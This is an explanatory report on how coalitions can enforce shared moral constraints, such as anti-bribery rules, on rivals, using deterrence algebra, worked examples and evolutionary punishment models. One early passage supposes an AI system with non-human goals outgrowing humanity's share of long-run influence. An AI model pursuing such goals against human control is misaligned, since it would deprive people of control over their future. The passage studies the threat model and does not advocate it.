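# Coalitions that enforce shared moral constraints on all competitors

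## The competitive cost of moral constraints and the idea of enforcing them on everyone

People, firms and states often refuse to do things they consider wrong, such as bribing, lying, killing or keeping slaves, even when they would benefit. If their competitors have no such constraint, those who refuse can lose business, territory or power, and in a long contest they can be displaced entirely. They can respond by giving up the constraint, or by joining with others who share it and enforcing it on everyone, so that nobody gains by lacking it. Whether such enforcement can work is a question for philosophy, game theory and political science, and some historical cases test it.

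Foreign bribery is a clear example of the problem. From 1977 the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act barred American companies from paying foreign officials to win contracts. Germany and Britain had no such ban, and, as Brewster recounts in *Enforcing the FCPA* (2017), even let their companies deduct bribes from tax. If an American and a German builder with equal costs and skill had bid for the same foreign power station in 1980, the German could have bribed the minister and deducted the bribe, which the American could not lawfully have done.

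The American builder is working under a constraint, meaning a kind of act that an agent refuses to do even when it would serve the agent's goals. An agent that accepts and keeps the constraint is a holder. A competitor that does what the constraint forbids is a violator, even if it never accepted the constraint, so the German builder is a violator although it broke no German law. The competitive handicap is the resources, growth or power that the holder forgoes relative to the violator. The bribery case is only partly a moral one. Many American firms kept the rule only because it was the law, and Senator Frank Church, who held hearings on the payments, described the issue as one of foreign policy, not morality. The firms' motives made no difference to their competitive position.

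The size of the handicap is harder to determine. In 1981 the General Accounting Office, the auditor of the US Congress, surveyed companies about the Act, and more than 30 per cent of the respondents with foreign business cited the bribery ban as a cause of lost American sales. The survey measured what companies believed about a law they disliked, rather than how many contracts they lost. The complaint gained ground again after February 2025, when President Trump ordered a pause in prosecutions, which have since resumed. President Carter called bribery "competitively unnecessary" when he signed the Act, and the lawyer Martin J. Weinstein argues that it is too unpredictable to work as a strategy. If they are right, a coalition (a group that keeps a moral constraint and acts together to make others keep it) would have little competitive disadvantage to remove in this case.

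Still, the belief in a handicap was enough to shape policy. Some companies lobbied for repeal, while others, especially General Electric, lobbied for a treaty that would put their rivals under the same rule. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of rich economies, produced one in 1997. American agencies brought 40 cases in the twenty years before the treaty and 428 in the twenty years after it, when seven of the ten largest penalties fell on foreign companies. Brewster argues that prosecutors could enforce the rule aggressively only once they could charge both American companies and their foreign rivals. The timing fits, but the treaty cannot explain the whole increase, because a 2002 law on corporate fraud also gave prosecutors new tools.

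### Copying a rival or stopping it

A holder that faces a successful rival might hope to imitate it. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) made this hope precise in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He assumes that for any strategy one agent could use to gain long-run influence, a similarly sized group with other values has an equally good one. In his example, an AI system whose goals are not human goals controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99. The humans can be thought of as 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI can, then by symmetry each should end up with as much as the AI does, and humans keep 99 per cent of the influence over the future. The parties' values affect only what each eventually does with the influence it gains.

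A moral constraint breaks the symmetry. If the rival's best strategy includes fraud, a group that will not commit fraud must use its own second-best strategy. Even a small gap matters when growth compounds. If the 1 per cent grows one percentage point a year faster than the 99 per cent, it draws level after about 460 years (the natural logarithm of 99, divided by 0.01). With a five-point advantage, it draws level after about 92 years.

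Christiano writes that scruples about how to acquire resources probably break the assumption "unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous". He closes with the related point that a majority does not have to copy what a minority does, because it can stop the minority from doing it. Copying a liar would require the holders to lie, while stopping one requires strength and agreement among themselves. In the example, they begin with 99 times the rival's strength and their lead shrinks every year, so the option is most valuable at the start. Christiano discusses this only briefly and doesn't explain how 99 separate groups would come to agree, which of them would bear the burden of enforcement, or whether they could crush anyone without violating their own constraints.

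### A code that favours its followers

A moral code can also spread without its followers crushing those who reject it. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) sketches a code that tells its followers to give one another preferential treatment. Once enough agents accept the code, and if they can monitor and enforce compliance, outsiders may find it in their own interest to join, whatever they think of its merits. Each new member makes the preferential treatment more valuable, so the code could become universal.

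Some simple algebra, which is not Bostrom's, shows where the tipping point would lie. Suppose an agent loses *c* by following the code and would gain *b* if everybody treated it favourably. Let *p* be the fraction of agents who follow the code. If favours are proportional to the number of followers, a follower gains *pb*, so joining is in an agent's interest when *pb* is greater than *c*, or when *p* exceeds *c/b*. If *c* is 2 and *b* is 10, more than a fifth of the population must follow the code before self-interest leads the rest to join. Below a fifth, agents follow it only out of conviction. If *c* is greater than *b*, joining is never in an agent's interest, however many others follow the code. Monitoring matters because an impostor who passes for a follower gains *pb* without losing *c*.

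This mechanism can spread bad moral codes as well as good ones. Slaveholders who favoured other slaveholders, for example, could spread their code in the same way. A universal code that was prescriptive enough would amount to what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, and he acknowledges that singletons can be good, bad or neutral.

The anti-bribery convention put companies from member countries on an equal footing with one another but left outsiders free to bribe, and it seems to have increased bribery among those outsiders. Jensen and Malesky (2018) found that in Vietnam, bribery fell among companies from member countries but rose among companies from non-member countries. The rise was large enough to offset the fall, according to *Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?*, a Duke University summary of the research.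 In *“Leakage” in international regulatory regimes*, Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) built a formal model in which a single treaty produces both effects.

Leakage does not necessarily mean that the treaty hurt members' companies. Lorenzo Crippa, a political scientist at the University of Glasgow, compared foreign investment between pairs of countries with an estimate of what it would have been without the convention, and concluded that such rules do not necessarily harm the firms under them. Both results can hold because outsiders can pay more bribes without taking investment away from insiders. But a coalition that aims to reduce bribery, and not just to secure fair terms for its members, still has to care about bribery by outsiders.

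### Competitors who would stop and competitors who would not

Some competitors outside the coalition would be glad to see the whole contest end, while others are winning it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith drew this distinction in 2025, and he explains it at length in Forethought's podcast interview *Consciousness and competition*. Some competition leaves every party worse off than an available alternative. In an arms race, for example, both sides pay for weapons they would rather not need and would prefer smaller arsenals if each could trust the other. Carlsmith does not think coordinating to limit such competition is easy in practice, but he is fairly hopeful about it because nobody involved wants the race for its own sake.

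He regards the other case as more serious. In this case, one side's values give it the advantage, so it has no reason to want the contest to end. One of his examples is a refusal to lie, cheat or steal, which puts the side that refuses at a disadvantage. His most extreme example is a "locust", an agent that values growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. In a race between locusts and more ordinary agents to settle the galaxies, a settler could perhaps reach the next galaxy 1 per cent faster by burning up a whole one. Agents who want galaxies for something else, such as happy lives or paperclips, would all gladly agree not to do this. The locust would gain nothing from such an agreement, because it values the consumption itself. The others can then match its waste, which defeats their purpose, or fall behind.

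Nobody knows whether space travel offers that trade, and Carlsmith admits that he gets to pick the locust's values, from all possible values, so that they beat his own. He has also come to dislike the word "locust" because it marks out an enemy in advance. The distinction survives these doubts and also applies to more ordinary cases. Two equally good builders who both bribe the same minister are in something like an arms race, and they would sign a ban at once because it would save them both money. A bad builder who wins contracts only by bribing has every reason to resist the same ban, because it would end those contracts.

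Competitors differ in what they want, and this matters to a coalition. Some share the moral constraint and would break it only because they fear losing to competitors who break it. Some are indifferent to it and, for example, bribe when bribes win contracts and stop when bribes cost too much. Others want what the constraint forbids.

Agreement works best on competitors who already want to keep the constraint but lack assurance that their rivals will keep it too. General Electric, which campaigned for a treaty, fits this description at least in part, though it had also concluded that doing business without bribes was in its own interest. A promise does much less to hold an indifferent competitor, which will sign and then cheat if it gains by cheating. Such a competitor responds to deterrence, which means ensuring that agents would lose more than they gain from a violation, so that they choose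 not to commit it. The German company Siemens paid American authorities $800 million over foreign bribes, still the largest penalty under the Act when Brewster wrote. A penalty that large can deter even a company that is morally indifferent to bribery. Favours for those who comply, as in Bostrom's code, can also give indifferent competitors a reason to comply.

Deterrence can work even on competitors who want what the rule forbids. An agent that values growth will hold back if the penalty would take away more growth than the violation would bring. Deterrence fails when the forbidden act is worth more to the agent than anything the coalition can take from it, or when the agent expects to lose everything anyway. The remaining option is incapacitation, which means removing an agent's ability to commit violations. Carlsmith's version is to prevent values that defeat deterrence from arising, or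 to prevent agents who hold them from becoming strong enough to dominate the competition. In principle, incapacitation works on every competitor, whatever it wants. But the coalition has to act before any violation, on a guess about what an agent wants, and an indifferent rival can be hard to tell from a hostile one until the incentives change. Carlsmith finds the restrictions this might involve disturbing, partly because they could lead to value lock-in, a lasting state in which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt others.

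### Three conditions that could stop competition from setting the future

If no coalition forms, the result may be what Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls an evolutionary future, in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future is not bad by definition. Assadi's historical example is the rise of farming. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers could, so they tended to win fights over territory, and over thousands of years hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than the people they displaced. Nobody had decided on this change, and nobody could have stopped it with Stone Age technology.

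Assadi names three conditions that could prevent such an outcome. A world government could use its monopoly of force to ban practices that bring an advantage but that people do not want. Strong multilateral coordination could let separate states or groups do the same without a common ruler. A strong defensive advantage could let each community ignore its competitors, because they could not conquer it however strong they grew. The people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean may have had this kind of protection before farming peoples had ships that could reach them.

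None of the three conditions guarantees that anyone will choose well, or choose at all. Assadi claims only that it is difficult to see how to avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of them. If we accept this, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least the product of three others: the probability that there is no world government, the probability that strong coordination is also missing in that case, and the probability that defence has no strong advantage when both are missing. Assadi proposes no figures, but as an illustration, probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 would give 0.21. Someone would have to be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold to put the product near zero.

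If defense had a strong advantage over offense, groups with a moral constraint could follow it themselves without having to enforce it on others, but this would not help the people whom violators enslave or kill elsewhere. This report covers world government and multilateral coordination, which both work by holding others to a rule.

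## How joint punishment can cancel the gain from breaking a rule

A coalition can hold a rival to a rule the rival doesn't accept by making violations unprofitable. Suppose a builder bribes a minister to win a contract. If the coalition finds out, it imposes a loss on the builder, perhaps a fine or a ban from other contracts. A builder that foresees this will multiply the loss by the chance of detection and compare the result with the profit on the contract. If the expected loss is at least as large as the profit, the bribe isn't worth paying.

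Let *g* be the gain from a violation, *q* the probability of detection and *P* the penalty. To deter violations, *qP* must at least equal *g*. If the coalition detects one violation in ten, the penalty must be at least ten times the gain. A penalty of $800 million, the amount Siemens paid American authorities, would then cancel a gain of up to $80 million.

The economist Gary Becker built a theory of crime on this comparison in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968. He assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more utility from it than from any other use of their time and resources. If they are neutral about risk, only the product *qP* matters, so a coalition could halve the chance of detection, double the penalty and deter just as well. Becker saw that this could save resources, because detection uses up police and courts, while a heavier penalty need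 not. By this reasoning, the coalition should make the penalty ruinous and the chance of detection tiny.

In practice, heavier penalties can make up for a lower chance of conviction only up to a point. A violator cannot lose more than it has, and judges and juries may refuse to convict when the penalty is ruinous. Becker also cites studies in which offenders usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. In his theory, this means that offenders like risk, so rare, heavy penalties deter them poorly.

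Deterrence depends more on what potential violators believe about detection than on the true rate. The psychologist Tom Tyler argues in *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024) that people respond to their own estimate of the chance of being caught and punished, so a coalition that detects violations in secret deters nobody until others learn about the detection. *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement* lists the speed of punishment with its likelihood and severity as the three elements of classic deterrence theory. Speed matters especially among competitors because they can reinvest what they gain. A gain that grows by 7 per cent a year doubles in about ten years, so a fixed penalty imposed ten years late is half as large relative to the gain.

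### A worked example with two thresholds

The figures in this example are illustrative. Of 100 agents, a share *s* are holders who punish, and the rest violate in every round. A violator gains 4 units from each violation. The coalition detects half of all violations and imposes a penalty of 20*s* units for each one it detects. The penalty grows with *s* because a larger coalition can do more damage. The punishers together lose 1 unit for every 4 units of penalty they impose.

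A violator gains 4 a round and expects to lose half of 20*s*, so it nets 4 − 10*s*. The coalition catches half of the 100(1 − *s*) violators and takes 20*s* from each, a total of 1,000*s*(1 − *s*). The 100*s* holders lose a quarter of that total by punishing and share the loss equally, so each punishing holder nets −2.5(1 − *s*).

| Share of holders (*s*) | Violator nets | Punishing holder nets | Violator's lead |
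|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.00 | −2.25 | 5.25 |
| 0.20 | 2.00 | −2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.00 | −1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.52 | −1.20 | −1.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.70 | −3.00 | −0.75 | −2.25 |
| 0.90 | −5.00 | −0.25 | −4.75 |

If nobody punished, a violator would lead a holder by 4 in each round. A coalition of 10 that punishes falls behind by 5.25, so it would do better to tolerate the violations. Punishing narrows the gap only when the coalition has more than a fifth of the agents.

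Violators stop gaining from breaking the rule at *s* = 0.40, but holders who punish do worse than violators until *s* reaches 0.52. Which threshold matters depends on how agents change their behaviour. Agents that calculate their own gains and losses will stop violating at 0.40. If agents copy whoever is doing best, or if the faster-growing type gradually takes over, the coalition needs 0.52. Between the two thresholds, an agent that keeps violating loses resources every round, but more slowly than the holders who punish it. A second-order free rider, which keeps the rule but leaves the punishing to others, nets zero and so does better than both.

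Either threshold can act as a tipping point. Above it, each agent that joins the coalition increases the penalty for the remaining violators and leaves fewer of them to punish, which gives the next agent more reason to join. Below it, each desertion has the opposite effect. In the uniform-fine model of *Punishment in bipartite societies* (2026), cooperation also takes over only if the initial share of cooperators exceeds a critical level.

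Each holder also loses less by punishing when the coalition is large. At *s* = 0.4, 40 holders punish 60 violators, and each holder loses 1.5 a round by doing so. At *s* = 0.9, each loses only 0.25, even though the penalty has risen from 8 to 18, because 90 holders share the work of punishing 10 violators. If the penalty makes those 10 stop, the holders no longer lose anything by punishing. They would still need resources to watch for violations, which the example doesn't count.

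### What happens when detection falls

The example is very sensitive to *q*, the chance of detection. Agents stop gaining from violations when *s* reaches 0.2/*q*. If the coalition detects a quarter of violations instead of half, that threshold doubles to 0.80, and holders do as well as violators only at 0.84. If it detects fewer than one in five, the last violator still gains from violating, even when every other agent is in the coalition.

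Punishment can make detection less likely because it gives violators a reason to hide. *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses* reviews research on offenders who respond to risk by changing how they offend instead of stopping. Suppose a violator in the example can halve its chance of detection by spending 1 unit on concealment. It then nets 3 − 5*s*, so violating remains profitable until the coalition reaches 0.60 instead of 0.40. Heavier penalties make concealment more valuable, so a coalition that raises them may also have to spend more on detection.

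### Concentrating a limited capacity to punish

The example assumes that the coalition can punish every violation it detects. If its capacity is limited, each violator's chance of being punished falls as the number of violators grows. The crime-policy scholar Mark Kleiman gives a small example in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy. Al and Bob must each pay $10 to comply with a rule or risk a $15 penalty, and the enforcer can punish only one of them per round. If both violate, each faces an expected loss of $7.50, which is less than the cost of complying. Al moves first and expects Bob to follow him, so both violate.

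If the enforcer could punish both Al and Bob, both would comply and it would not need to punish either. It can get the same result with the capacity to punish only one, by announcing that if both violate, it will punish Al. Al is now certain to lose $15 if he violates, so he complies. That leaves Bob as the only possible violator, so he complies too. Kleiman extends the reasoning to any number of people, since nobody will violate if nobody wants to be first. He cites a strict probation programme called HOPE and a drug crackdown in High Point as signs that the method is feasible. In *When Brute Force Fails*, a report to the US Department of Justice, he adds that very lenient and very severe enforcement both result in little punishment, while moderate enforcement results in the most.

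A coalition that is too weak to punish everyone could therefore name one target, get it to comply and move on to the next. This can fail if a target violates anyway. If Al is stubborn, he uses up the only punishment available, and Bob can violate without being punished. The enforcer could avoid this by threatening Bob before Al, but only if it knew in advance which of them was stubborn.

### Punishers who wait until there are enough of them

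Since a small coalition falls behind when it punishes, it might do better to wait until it has grown. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models punishers who do this. Agents meet in groups of 18 and interact for 25 rounds on average. At the start, each punisher gives up some of its payoff to signal that it is willing to punish. If enough others signal too, the punishers cooperate and punish anyone who doesn't. Otherwise they do neither. Non-punishers start by defecting, but once punished they cooperate to avoid being punished again.

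Signaling has to involve a substantial loss, or liars would signal and then leave the punishing to others. The model also assumes that punishers lose less in total when they act together. In the baseline case, four punishers acting together each lose a sixteenth of what a lone punisher would, so their combined loss is a quarter as large. Punishment takes one and a half times as much from a defector as cooperating would, which satisfies the deterrence condition when punishment is certain.

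If groups form at random, rare punishers cannot spread. Each is usually the only punisher in its group, so it loses fitness by sending a signal that achieves nothing. Punishers have an advantage only in groups with exactly the required number of them, where losing any one would make cooperation collapse. Such groups become common only once punishers pass a critical share of the population, so this model also has a tipping point. Beyond that point, natural selection leads to a stable mixture of punishers and non-punishers.

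Rare punishers can spread under two further conditions. First, members of a group must be slightly more alike than they would be by chance. The model uses a relatedness of 0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging groups. Second, cooperation must produce a total benefit of four times what the cooperator gives up. Punishers who require a minimum of two to four participants, counting themselves, can then invade a population that has none. They cannot do so if the benefit is only twice what the cooperator gives up. In a group of 18, a minimum of four punishers secures about two thirds of the gains possible with higher minimums.

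The result depends heavily on the assumption that punishers lose less in total when more of them join in punishing a defector. Without it, punishment would be stable only when punishers were much more common. Moral coalitions face a further difficulty because their members keep the constraint whether or not anyone joins them, and so bear the full handicap throughout. The punishers in the model avoid most of it by defecting until there are enough of them to punish. Members of a moral coalition can also wait to punish, which spares them the losses from punishing, but they still lose ground to violators in the meantime.

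Many people seem to decide whether to punish based on whether others will. *People prefer coordinated punishment in cooperative interactions* (Molleman, Kölle and colleagues, 2019) reports two large experiments. In groups of three, a player gained 3 units by defecting, and each of the other two could spend 1 unit to take 3 from that player. Of the 584 participants willing to punish in at least one case, 43 per cent would punish only if the other potential punisher did too, and 32 per cent would punish regardless. The remaining quarter would punish only if the other did not.

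But 79 per cent of potential punishers in the first experiment never punished. When cooperators decided without regard to the other punisher, they chose to punish defectors 24 per cent of the time. At that rate, a defector with two cooperative partners would expect to lose about 1.4 units, less than half the gain from defecting. Participants played the game only once, though, so punishers could not hope to improve anyone's later behaviour.

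### When violators punish back

Boyd and colleagues assume that a greatly outnumbered target can do little harm to its punishers, but a coalition of firms or states can't rely on that. Suppose that violators in the worked example retaliate unit for unit without losing anything by it, so that punishers lose 4 units instead of 1 for every 4 they take. A punishing holder then nets −10(1 − *s*) units a round. Violators still stop gaining when *s* reaches 0.40, but each holder then loses 6 units a round, and holders don't do as well as violators until *s* reaches 0.70.

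In laboratory experiments, the prospect of revenge discourages people from punishing. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), participants could retaliate against those who punished them. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that had no punishment at all. Engelmann and Nikiforakis placed very few restrictions on who could punish whom and when, and found no evidence that punishment raised group earnings over time, though it did when targets could not take revenge. According to the review *Punishment*, most studies reporting that punishment increases cooperation do not allow retaliation, so they probably overstate what a coalition could achieve against rivals able to retaliate.

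Violators can also punish together. McCabe (2014) gave defectors this ability in *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators*, a direct reply to Boyd, Gintis and Bowles. Coordinated punishers could still invade a population of passive defectors, but not one of defectors who jointly punished cooperators.

*Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) models groups of five players who can pay into a fund that fines defectors, a fund that fines cooperators, or both. If players cannot see which funds exist before they act, the funds against cooperators reduce cooperation. If they can, the population settles into a stable mixture in which about 23 per cent of players support the fund against defectors and most of the rest cooperate only when that fund is present. Cooperation then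 occurs in 73 per cent of games. A lone player who starts a fund against cooperators does worse than everyone else, because the fund against defectors fines that player more than defecting saves.

Whether retaliation defeats a coalition therefore depends partly on who organises first and whether others can see it. The model assumes that the funds work as intended once they exist, and it leaves out corruption. Outsiders can also make matters worse. In *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026), cooperation was highest when an institution fined only defectors, and fell appreciably when it also fined the people who punished defectors.

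### Fines, force, refusal to trade and favours

The worked example doesn't specify the penalty, but the cost of imposing one depends on the method. A fine transfers resources instead of destroying them, and Becker puts its cost to society at about zero apart from the cost of collection. If the coalition in the example kept the fines, each holder would net 7.5(1 − *s*) a round, or 4.5 at *s* = 0.4, while the others kept violating the rule. The coalition would then have a reason to let violations continue, or to invent them. To collect fines, it would also need some power over the violator's assets. American authorities had that power over Siemens, but a group of rivals often lacks it.

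A coalition can use force against violators who have nothing it can take as a fine, and force can incapacitate them as well as deter them. But force is usually expensive, because prisons need guards, buildings and food. The American figures that Becker cites from the 1960s range from $0.38 a day for an adult on probation to $11 a day for a juvenile in detention. Force is also the method most likely to provoke retaliation in kind, and it may breach the coalition's own moral constraint.

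Holders can instead refuse to deal with violators. In *Outcasting* (2011), the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro describe law enforcement that uses no violence but denies the disobedient the benefits of cooperation and membership. They find examples in medieval Iceland and church law, and modern treaties that restrict trade with outsiders are another example. The coalition needs no police, but it gives up its own share of the lost trade. If both sides profit equally from trade, holders lose as much as violators do, and the threshold for drawing level is again 0.70. Holders lose less if they can replace the lost business by dealing with one another, which is easier in a large coalition. A small coalition may do violators little harm, since they can trade among themselves.

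Favours for fellow holders, as in Bostrom's self-enforcing code, suit a small coalition better. If, instead of punishing anyone, holders deal with one another on terms that leave each better off by 10*s*, they do as well as violators at *s* = 0.40, and even a coalition of 10 narrows the gap from 4 to 3. This works only if the favours create value, for example because people who trust one another need fewer lawyers and guards. A favour that just moves a unit from one holder to another leaves the coalition as a whole no better off.

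A coalition that attracts members with favours has to keep providing them after everyone has joined, whereas an effective threat of punishment takes few resources to maintain. *Collective punishment is more effective than collective reward for promoting cooperation* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2015) reports that result from an evolutionary model comparing the two approaches. A coalition could still begin with favours and switch to punishment once it was large enough to punish with few resources.

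Punishment can uphold bad rules, just as favours can. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* cites a field study of the Turkana, herders in East Africa, in which punishing deserters helped sustain cooperation in raiding parties.

### Very large violators

A violator ten times the size of the others might gain 40 from a violation instead of 4. With even odds of detection, the coalition would need a penalty of 80 to deter it. The ordinary penalty at *s* = 0.6 is 12, which is more than enough to deter a small violator but far too little for this one. If the coalition could concentrate its strength, it could bear the losses from imposing the larger penalty. At the original ratio, it would lose 20 in total, or a third of a unit for each of the 60 holders. A large violator may also find it harder to hide.

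However, the original ratio is unlikely to hold. Ten small violators each face the whole coalition alone, and the coalition can punish them in order, as in Kleiman's example. One large violator can use all of its strength against whichever holder moves first. Refusing to trade with it also hurts the holders more, because they depend on it more, and those who depend on it most will be the first to argue for an exception. *Outcasting as Inclusion and Exclusion* (2011), a comment on the law blog Opinio Juris, notes Hathaway and Shapiro's observation that countries which contribute a great deal to a legal regime are less likely to be outcast from it.

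### Agents that value the violation itself

Becker counts psychic as well as monetary income in the gain from an offence, so the deterrence condition formally covers an agent that values the forbidden act for its own sake. Valuing the act this way makes the gain *g* larger. But the coalition can take from an agent only what the agent would have kept by complying. If that is worth *L* to the agent, the penalty *P* cannot exceed *L*, and the expected penalty *qP* cannot exceed *qL*. If the probability of detection *q* is one half, deterrence is possible only if *L* is at least twice *g*.

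A slaveholder who mainly wants wealth has a lot to lose, since there are other ways to be rich. For someone who wants only to dominate other people, a life without slaves may have almost no value, so *L* is close to zero. Threatening to take that life away then won't deter them, and neither will a harsher penalty.

Such an agent might still keep the rule for a while if it expected the coalition to weaken, because breaking the rule now could cost it the chance to break it later. The more permanent the enforcement looks, the less the agent has to lose by breaking the rule now. Threats can even make breaking the rule more attractive. The criminologist John Braithwaite (2018) argues that punishment, or the threat of it, sometimes provokes defiance that makes crime more likely.

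A coalition that faces such an agent can leave it some permitted version of what it wants, which raises *L*, or it can incapacitate the agent. Becker notes that switching from fines to prison would reduce offences at least temporarily, because people cannot commit them while locked up. The reduction lasts only as long as the coalition keeps paying for imprisonment.

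## Who pays for punishing violators

When a coalition deters violators, everyone who keeps the constraint benefits, including those who did nothing to deter them. For example, a government could forbid its own companies to bribe but leave every prosecution of foreign companies to the Americans. Its companies would compete in a cleaner market, and it would pay no investigators and anger no trading partners. Such a government keeps the rule but is a second-order free rider, because it leaves the punishing to others. It would end each year a little richer than a government that prosecutes.

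In *Punish or perish?*, a 2007 review, the mathematician Karl Sigmund explains how second-order free riders, who comply but don't punish, can let violators return. In a population of punishers, a lone violator does badly because everyone punishes it. A lone free rider does as well as the punishers while there is nobody to punish, so free riders can become more common by chance. If a violator occasionally appears, the free riders do slightly better than the punishers, because only the punishers use resources to punish it. Eventually too few punishers remain to keep violators at a disadvantage, and violators displace both the punishers and the free riders.

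Moral conviction may not be enough to make a coalition's members punish violators. A person can refuse to own slaves, for example, and still be unwilling to pay to stop slaveholders.

The coalition could also punish members that fail to punish. Somebody has to bear that burden too, and a member that leaves it to others is a third-order free rider. *Why People Punish Defectors* (Henrich and Boyd, 2001) describes how other theorists had dealt with this regress. Many assumed that a state does the punishing, which only shifts the burden and can't explain cooperation in societies without states. Others assumed that punishing is no burden, although harming anyone takes at least some effort. A few let the chain of punishment go on forever, which Henrich and Boyd think looks like a mathematical trick. Rival states are like stateless societies in that no government stands over them.

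### The gap when violations are rare

A second-order free rider's only advantage over punishers is avoiding the payoff they lose by punishing. As in the earlier worked example, that loss is small when punishers act case by case and there is little to punish. Henrich and Boyd derive a similar result for a group whose members all mean to keep the rule but sometimes break it by mistake. If the group has *N* members, each breaks the rule with probability *e*, and each act of punishment lowers the punisher's payoff by *k*, then a punisher falls behind a free rider by about *Nek* a round. With 20 members who each break the rule once in a hundred rounds, and a loss of 1 unit per punishment, the gap is about 0.2 units a round. Deliberate violation is far less attractive than free riding, because it might gain an agent 10 units, but the agent loses 57 if each of the other 19 members takes 3 units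 from it.

The burden of punishing violators is heaviest when the coalition is new and lightest once it has succeeded. A coalition that can persuade its members to punish violators for the first few years may find it much easier to keep them doing so. But the burden never disappears completely, so something else has to offset it.

Enforcement might collapse if any punisher left, as it does in some groups in the model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles. A coalition could imitate this by enforcing its constraints only while every major member takes part. That would give each of them a strong reason to contribute, but it would also let any one of them stop enforcement.

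Reputation can also give members a reason to punish. Sigmund describes a model in which agents occasionally break the rule when they learn that the people around them don't punish. A member known to be lenient then attracts violations, so punishing protects the punisher as well as the group. Once established, punishers in the model can keep out both violators and second-order free riders, but they cannot invade a population of violators.

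Competition between groups may also favour punishers. Henrich and Boyd argue that once cooperation is stable in one group, it can spread through cultural group selection, in which the practices of more successful groups replace those of less successful ones. A coalition that covered every competitor would lose this support, because no outside group would be left to replace it if its punishers dwindled. However, *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) argues that modest punishment can bring about a great deal of cooperation without competition between groups.

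### Copying the majority

Henrich and Boyd's main answer to the free-rider problem depends on how people learn. People tend to copy whoever is most successful, which favours free riders. They also tend to copy what most others do, which favours punishers once punishing is common. In the model, the share *p* of people who punish changes in each round by

Δ*p* = *p*(1 − *p*)[(1 − *a*)*BD* + *a*(2*p* − 1)]

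Here *D* is the punishers' payoff minus the non-punishers' payoff, and *B* scales this difference to lie between −1 and 1. The weight *a* is how strongly people tend to copy the majority, relative to how strongly they tend to copy the successful.

When nearly everyone punishes, *p* is close to 1 and the last term is close to *a*. Punishing persists if *a* is greater than (1 − *a*) times the punishers' scaled loss. The scaled loss is their loss, about *Nek*, divided by the largest possible difference, about *Nh*, where *h* is the harm that one act of punishment does to its target. Group size cancels out, so *a* needs to exceed only about *ek/h*. With the figures above, that is 0.01 divided by 3, or a third of 1 per cent.

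Conformity could not sustain the rule itself so easily. Without punishment, the strength of conformity, *a*, would have to exceed one half for people to keep a rule that went against their own interests merely because others did. Henrich and Boyd consider this extremely unlikely, because a society with so much conformity could never adopt a new practice.

If *a* is below a third of 1 per cent, further levels of punishment can help. Members need to punish a non-punisher only when one member breaks the rule by mistake and another then mistakenly fails to punish the violation. With the same figures, those who punish non-punishers fall behind those who don't by less than 0.04 units a round. The gap keeps shrinking at higher levels, so at some level even very weak conformity is enough to keep punishment stable. Agents at the level below then do better to punish than to be punished, and the same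 reasoning applies at each lower level, down to the original rule.

Sigmund points out that copying the majority helps preserve a common practice but works against a rare one, so conformity helps violators as long as they are the majority. He also reports that experiments have failed to find evidence of higher-order punishment. It is unclear how far this mechanism applies to firms and states. Henrich and Boyd think people copy the majority because working out the best behaviour for every situation takes a lot of effort. A government that employs analysts to estimate what a sanctions policy will cost needs this shortcut less, and it may notice a small saving that an individual would miss.

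### Paying for enforcement in advance

In peer punishment, the kind discussed so far, each punisher decides whether to act against a violator and pays for it at the time. In pool punishment, members pay in advance for a common institution that punishes on their behalf, much as taxpayers pay for a police force. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011) compare the two in an evolutionary model in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*. They note that the first laboratory study of punishment in this kind of game, published by Toshio Yamagishi in 1986, used a common fund.

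In the model, groups of five can take part in a joint project. A cooperator contributes 1 unit, which the project triples and divides among the other four players, while a defector contributes nothing. If everyone contributes, each player gains 2 units. Anyone can stay out and earn 1 unit elsewhere. A peer punisher contributes and then spends 0.7 units to take 0.7 from each defector in its group. A pool punisher pays 0.7 into a fund beforehand, and the fund fines each defector 0.7 for every pool punisher in the group.

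In a population of 100 where players copy anyone doing better and very rarely try something at random, the long-run results depend on whether second-order free riders pay the same fines as defectors.

| Punishment available | Second-order free riders fined? | Share of peer punishers | Share of pool punishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool only | No | – | 14% |
| Pool only | Yes | – | about 100% |
| Peer only | Either | 94% | – |
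| Both | No | 95% | 0.3% |
| Both | Yes | about 0% | about 100% |

Pool punishment does badly without second-order fines because cooperators who don't pay into the fund save 0.7 units every round. Pool punishers spend that amount even in rounds without defectors, when peer punishers spend nothing.

The fund can solve this problem because its members can see at once who hasn't paid. With peer punishment, nobody can tell a punisher from someone who would never punish as long as everybody contributes to the project, so second-order free riders can multiply unnoticed. With second-order fines, a player who withholds 0.7 units from a group containing four pool punishers loses 2.8, so paying is the better choice even if nobody has broken the rule for years.

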